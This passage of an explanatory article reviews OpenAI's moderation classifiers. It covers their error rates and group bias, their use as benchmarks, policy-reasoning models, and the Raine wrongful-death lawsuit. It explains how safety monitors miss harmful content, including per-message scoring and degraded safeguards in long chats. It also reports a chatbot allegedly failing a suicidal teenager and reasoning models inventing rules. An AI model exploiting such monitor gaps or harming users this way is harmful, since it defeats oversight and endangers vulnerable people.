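| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 41.1% | 8.9% |

Amazon's service did much better on Civil Comments, with false positive and false negative rates of about 8%. On SBIC, it missed 25.1% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's service was the most accurate of the five on HateXplain.

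Hateful comments are much rarer on most websites than in these balanced datasets. If one comment in 100 were hateful and the error rates matched those on Civil Comments, about 96% of the comments OpenAI flagged would not be hateful.

Some of the errors came from the choice of threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen hateful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. On SBIC, OpenAI's service gave the hateful text the higher score 81.1% of the time, more often than any of the others. It still missed over half the hateful posts, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

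All of these queries date from March to August 2024, so they tested the model that omni-moderation replaced. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested the current model on messages written by language models, 900 simulating people in a mental-health crisis and 900 ordinary messages about health. Omni-moderation flagged 41.9% of the crisis messages, missing 523, and raised one false alarm.

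Eight of the nine researchers work for Verily, a health technology company that makes a competing filter. That filter caught 99% of the crisis messages, but Verily designed the dataset. The nine crisis types also include neglect and psychosis, for which OpenAI has no category. On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, chosen for its suicide and self-harm category, omni-moderation caught 88.2% of the crises and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other messages. This second test is probably a better guide to how omni-moderation handles self-harm.

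Omni-moderation's low recall comes with fewer false alarms. Nelson and colleagues estimated that if 2% of messages were crises, 89.5% of its flags would be correct on text like Verily's, compared with 71.6% for Verily's own filter. A service that wants to find nearly everyone in danger and has staff to check the false alarms would still prefer Verily's filter.

### The dispute over bias

Some critics say that the classifier restricts legitimate opinions about groups. Writing in UnHerd (2022), the mathematician and software engineer Brian Chau objected that OpenAI had labelled template sentences such as "[group] is selfish" as hateful. Chau pointed out that, in surveys, people of different nationalities differ in how selfish they consider themselves, and predicted that the filter would treat a mention of such statistics as hate, but reported no test of this. A statement about survey averages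 also differs from the blanket insults in the templates, and OpenAI's rules class neutral statements about a group as harmless. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado tested the endpoint and found that it flagged identical insults more often for some groups than for others.

Other researchers worry that such systems silence the minorities they are meant to protect. Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "gay" and "jews" made OpenAI's service more likely to flag harmless text. They read a sample of its false positives and found that about 15% were neutral sentences that mentioned a group, 12% were descriptive statements, 10% used reclaimed slurs and 6% argued against hate speech. They thought another 10% were hateful texts that the dataset had mislabelled.

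These complaints could have the same cause. If the name of a group raises the score by itself, the classifier will flag both insults against that group and harmless sentences about it more often. The descriptive statements in Hartmann and colleagues' sample give Chau's prediction some support, since the service sometimes misclassifies descriptions as hate.

A model can easily learn this pattern from its training data. In the HateXplain dataset, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences with neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate.

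To measure the effect directly, they swapped the name of a marginalised group for that of a dominant one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This gave 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Across the five services, most marginalised groups received higher hate scores than the dominant groups, with the strongest effect for LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five, but it still separated hateful from harmless comments less well for some groups. On Civil Comments, the measure based on random pairs was 87% for text about Latinx people and 72% for text about LGBTQIA+ people.

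Omni-moderation seems to rely less on the names of groups. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested it and six other systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates such as "All [group] are criminals", with 125 groups. The test also included positive sentences. Omni-moderation gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members an average hate score of 0.03, while the French company Mistral's moderation service gave them more than 0.99. Omni-moderation also gave low scores, between 0.018 and 0.142, to praise that referred to people by a racial slur. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.855 and 0.998. Whether to allow "All [slur] are great people" is a policy question, and many platforms would block it.

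The name of the group mattered more in hostile sentences. Omni-moderation gave the same set of sentences an average score of 0.814 when the target was Christians and 0.417 when it was "woke people". OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but does not list political views, so some of this gap follows from its rules. The rules would not justify a gap between men and women, or between two religions.

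Omni-moderation's scores also varied more than any other system's. Fasching and Lelkes treat this as a sign of inconsistency, which seems too harsh, because their sentences ranged from "are too sensitive" to calls for extermination and a good classifier should score those differently. Mistral's service was the most consistent because it gave nearly all the sentences a very high score.

In 2022 Markov and colleagues wrote that the template data reduced bias "to some degree". OpenAI repeats this in the 2026 document and adds that its models may still be biased against some groups. It cites the improved AUPRC for hate in an earlier version of the model as evidence of progress, but gives no measurement of bias in omni-moderation.

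### The public test set as a benchmark

The test set that OpenAI released in 2022 has become a common benchmark for other safety classifiers, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label text according to a written policy. Both models had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 82.8% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner and 79.8% for its general model gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI did not include the Moderation endpoint in the comparison.

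For this test, OpenAI gave the models its current internal policies, adapting one policy because the rules had changed since 2022. The scores therefore depend partly on how well its 2025 policies match labels from three years earlier. On the chatbot queries Lin and colleagues collected, the same four models scored between 79.3% and 81.3%, whereas the endpoint had an F1 of 20.6% in 2023. The newer models are far more capable, but they also had a short prompt written for that test, which reduces the mismatch in categories.

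Results from outside OpenAI are lower. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safety classifiers on five sets of prompts, including OpenAI's, on which their F1 scores ranged from 68.8% to 81.0%. Qwen3Guard came last on OpenAI's set despite having the second-best average over all five sets, and ShieldGemma came second with 80.5% despite having the worst average.

Many of the other sets consist largely of blatantly harmful requests, which favours models that flag readily. Such models seem to score worse on OpenAI's set. When Zaratiana and colleagues made their own model, GLiGuard, flag any text it assigned a harm category, its average score rose from 87.0% to 87.7%, but its score on OpenAI's set fell from 73.0% to 69.0%.

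Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, drew on the set and five other sources for part of a new benchmark of 33 moderation systems. They checked by hand that each borrowed text fitted their own categories, which avoids some of the problems of scoring a model against another organisation's rules.

Zaratiana and colleagues have also questioned some of the labels in OpenAI's set. They examined some of the texts labelled undesired that their model, GLiGuard, had passed as safe. All were first-person accounts of accidents, sports injuries or past self-harm, and none asked for anything harmful. The researchers consider "safe" a defensible answer, though they have an interest in excusing their model's misses. Under the 2022 rules, a graphic description of self-harm counts as undesired even when the writer is recounting personal experience, so some of those labels may be correct by OpenAI's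 definition. The criticism is stronger for sports injuries, which don't fit any of the five categories well.

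## How the classifier is used in deployed AI systems

Markov and colleagues expected a good content classifier to help moderate what language models produce, evaluate the models, and guide them towards safer behaviour. Moderation is much easier to document than the other two uses.

Markov and colleagues wrote that companies offering language models want assurance that their models won't produce banned content. Some of these companies' customers also need tighter control, for example in educational products or where an offensive reply could damage a brand. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) names two companies that use the moderation API for this purpose. Grammarly uses it as one safeguard on its AI writing assistant, and ElevenLabs combines it with in-house tools to scan what its audio products generate. OpenAI chose these examples for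 a launch announcement and gave no figures for how much content either company blocks.

To evaluate a model, researchers send it difficult prompts and check whether the replies are safe. OpenAI still does this, but in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard a language model grades the replies. Many of the report's categories, such as "hate/threatening" and "self-harm/intent", have the same names as the endpoint's. OpenAI's recent models did so well on its older prompts that it could no longer use them to compare the models, so it built a harder set from longer, more realistic conversations. On requests for non-violent illicit advice, the larger gpt-oss model avoided unsafe replies 100% of the time on the old set and 69.2% on the new one.

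The 2024 announcement and the 2026 document for developers present the endpoint only as a tool for checking content. A classifier could also guide a model by filtering its training data or by penalising undesired replies during training. OpenAI now guides its reasoning models by a different method, deliberative alignment, which trains them on the safety policies themselves so that they can reason about what is safe.

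### What the endpoint returns and how it has changed

The endpoint returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus an overall flag. The developer, or OpenAI in its own products, decides what to do with the results. In its documentation, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or taking action against the account. It advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. One reason is that the classifier can flag a chatbot's refusal that discusses harmful content, so an application that blocked every flagged reply would sometimes hide refusals from users.

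In 2022 developers could use the endpoint for free only on text from OpenAI's models. That limit no longer applied by September 2024, when ElevenLabs was using the endpoint on content from its own products. OpenAI then moved the endpoint to omni-moderation, which is free for all developers within rate limits. The new model introduced the two "illicit" categories and accepts images for six of the thirteen categories: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and the three self-harm categories.

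If a developer sends an image without text, seven of the moderation API's categories always get a score of 0 because the model doesn't check images for them. These include sexual content involving minors. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child abuse images to omni-moderation, and offers approved organisations a separate classifier.

OpenAI also calibrated the scores to reflect the probability that content breaks its rules. With perfect calibration, 80 of every 100 texts that score 0.8 would be violations. But on a website where violations are much rarer than in OpenAI's data, more of those 100 texts will probably be false alarms, so developers still need to test thresholds on their own traffic. In 2024 OpenAI promised more consistent scores across future models, but it now warns in its documentation that developers may have to adjust their own rules when it upgrades the model.

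The gains were largest outside English. On OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, the new model improved on the old one by 42% overall and did better in 98% of the languages. Its score in Telugu was 6.4 times as high. The test used AUPRC, which cannot exceed 1, so the old model scored at most about 0.16. OpenAI describes the test set as hard, but the old model still seems to have offered Telugu speakers little protection.

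By late 2026, developers could also request moderation scores in the same call that generates a reply, with one set of scores for the input and another for the reply. The scores don't stop the model from generating a reply, so the application has to check them before showing the text. If the application displays the reply as it is generated, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, when the user may have already read it. Moderation can also fail and return an error, so the developer needs a rule for handling unchecked replies.

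The method for building the training set has changed less than the service. In the June 2026 document, OpenAI describes a repeating loop of de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert labelling and targeted synthetic text, and cites the 2022 paper for details, so the loop has outlasted the original model. The document does not mention domain-adversarial training, which lost most of its advantage in 2022 once the team added labelled production text. Because the document describes a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, it is weaker evidence of how the company trains new classifiers in 2026.

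### Models that apply a written policy

To train a classifier this way, annotators read the policy and label thousands of examples. The classifier learns the rule from the labels and is never given the policy it is supposed to enforce. If OpenAI decides that neutral depictions of violence should now count as violence, people have to correct the labels and retrain the model.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss-safeguard models that developers can download, change and run on their own computers. Unlike the moderation endpoint, each model takes a written policy along with the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Developers can change the rules by editing the policy. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could write one about fake reviews. The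 endpoint has no category for either, and training a new classifier would require labelled examples.

OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained the model by giving it policies to apply and rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. Training still uses human labels, but they teach the model how to apply policies in general, so OpenAI can change a policy without collecting a new training set.

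In one internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3% and the general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. The strict marking partly explains the low scores. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used, but with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 94% of the time on each would score only 54%. Training for this task raised the larger gpt-oss model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%.

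OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, though it gives no figures for the difference. It suggests that developers consider training one for more complex risks. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. The written reasoning can also contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy, which may mislead a developer who reads it to check a decision.

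For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers like those behind the moderation endpoint to pick out content on the subject. Safety Reasoner then classifies the model's output on that content in more detail, which helps determine how the system should respond. OpenAI describes this as part of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In image generation and Sora 2, its video generator, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some other cases it runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene later. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

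A rough calculation shows the benefit of combining the two models. The imaginary self-harm classifier from earlier flags 360 of the 400 real cases in a million prompts, along with 9,996 harmless ones. If the reasoner checks these flagged prompts with the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate, it confirms 324 of the real cases and wrongly confirms about 100 harmless prompts. Precision rises from 3.5% to 76%, and the expensive model processes only about 1% of the prompts. The real gain would probably be smaller, because prompts that the first model misclassifies are also likely to be difficult for the second.

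The reasoner can't recover the 40 cases that the first classifier missed, so OpenAI wants high recall at that stage. But if raising recall to 99% also raised the false positive rate to 10%, the reasoner would have to process about 100,000 prompts instead of 10,000. Omni-moderation missed more than half of the simulated crisis messages in Nelson and colleagues' test. A first filter that missed so many would be of little use, but OpenAI would presumably set a much lower threshold for this purpose. It does not disclose whether the filter is omni-moderation or a similar model.

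### The Raine lawsuit

Flagging a message protects someone only if it leads to a useful response. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company's systems detected the crisis and did not act on it.

Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to them, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT refuses some requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that the Moderation API gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of 0%.

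They present these figures as OpenAI's own records but do not explain how they obtained the scores. The later *First Amended Complaint* repeats the figures without explaining this either. The family had found the conversations on Adam's devices, and the endpoint is free, so their lawyers could have submitted the messages to it themselves. If they did, the scores would show how the public service rates those messages, but not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time or whether any employee saw it.

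The 0% score is hard to interpret for the same reason. Omni-moderation accepts images for its self-harm category, so a lack of support can't explain the score. The model may have misclassified the photograph, or the photograph may have looked harmless without the conversation around it.

The parents also claim, citing OpenAI documentation, that the API can detect self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure would be weak evidence of a good detector, because self-harm content is so rare that a detector that never flagged anything would have been right even more often on OpenAI's 2022 production samples.

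OpenAI replied in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and denied that the chatbot had caused his death. It said Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years and about cries for help that others had ignored. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to blame everyone else, including Adam. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. Neither this statement nor Insurance Journal's account of the filing addresses the moderation scores.

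In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

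One of the parents' demands could affect how OpenAI trains its classifiers. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* that they want the court to order the deletion of models and training data built from minors' conversations without appropriate safeguards. The moderation models learn partly from production traffic, but the 2026 document does not specify whether that traffic includes minors' conversations with ChatGPT.

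Both sides may be right on those points, since ChatGPT could have urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times without OpenAI ever stopping a conversation. They disagree about what OpenAI should have done. The amended complaint quotes rules from May 2024 under which ChatGPT should encourage users to seek support and offer crisis resources, but "should not change or quit the conversation". The parents argue that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged. There is also a reasonable case for the rule, since someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may experience a refusal as rejection. But OpenAI had other options, such as asking a trained person to review the conversation. After the parents sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that would alert parents if it determines that a teenager may be in distress.

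Scoring each message separately makes it harder to know when to take such a step. "I've made up my mind about Friday" is harmless in most conversations but alarming after weeks of messages about suicide. A classifier that receives only that sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

Applying a threshold to each message separately also fails to account for the combined evidence from several messages. According to the parents' figures, a 50% threshold would have excluded 196 of the 377 flagged messages. But if ten messages each had an independent 30% chance of being a real sign of danger, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was real. In practice, the chances aren't independent. A novelist writing about suicide might trigger the same false alarm every day, so a simple running total would flag novelists too.

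A system that tracks the percentage of flagged messages might miss an increase that a weekly count would show. According to the amended complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. The number of flagged messages grew at roughly the same rate, so their share of the total may hardly have changed.

The parents allege that OpenAI's technology could already analyse whole conversations. The endpoint's documentation describes scores for individual requests but doesn't mention a running record for each user. A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can judge a full chat, but someone has to give it the earlier messages, and a pattern may extend over many separate chats. The case isn't evidence of how well OpenAI's layered review of GPT-5 works, because GPT-5 came out four months after Adam's death.

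Long conversations can also weaken the chatbot's own safeguards. In a post published the day the parents sued and quoted in the amended complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The amended complaint also cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which handled requests for self-harm instructions successfully 100% of the time with single prompts and 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns.
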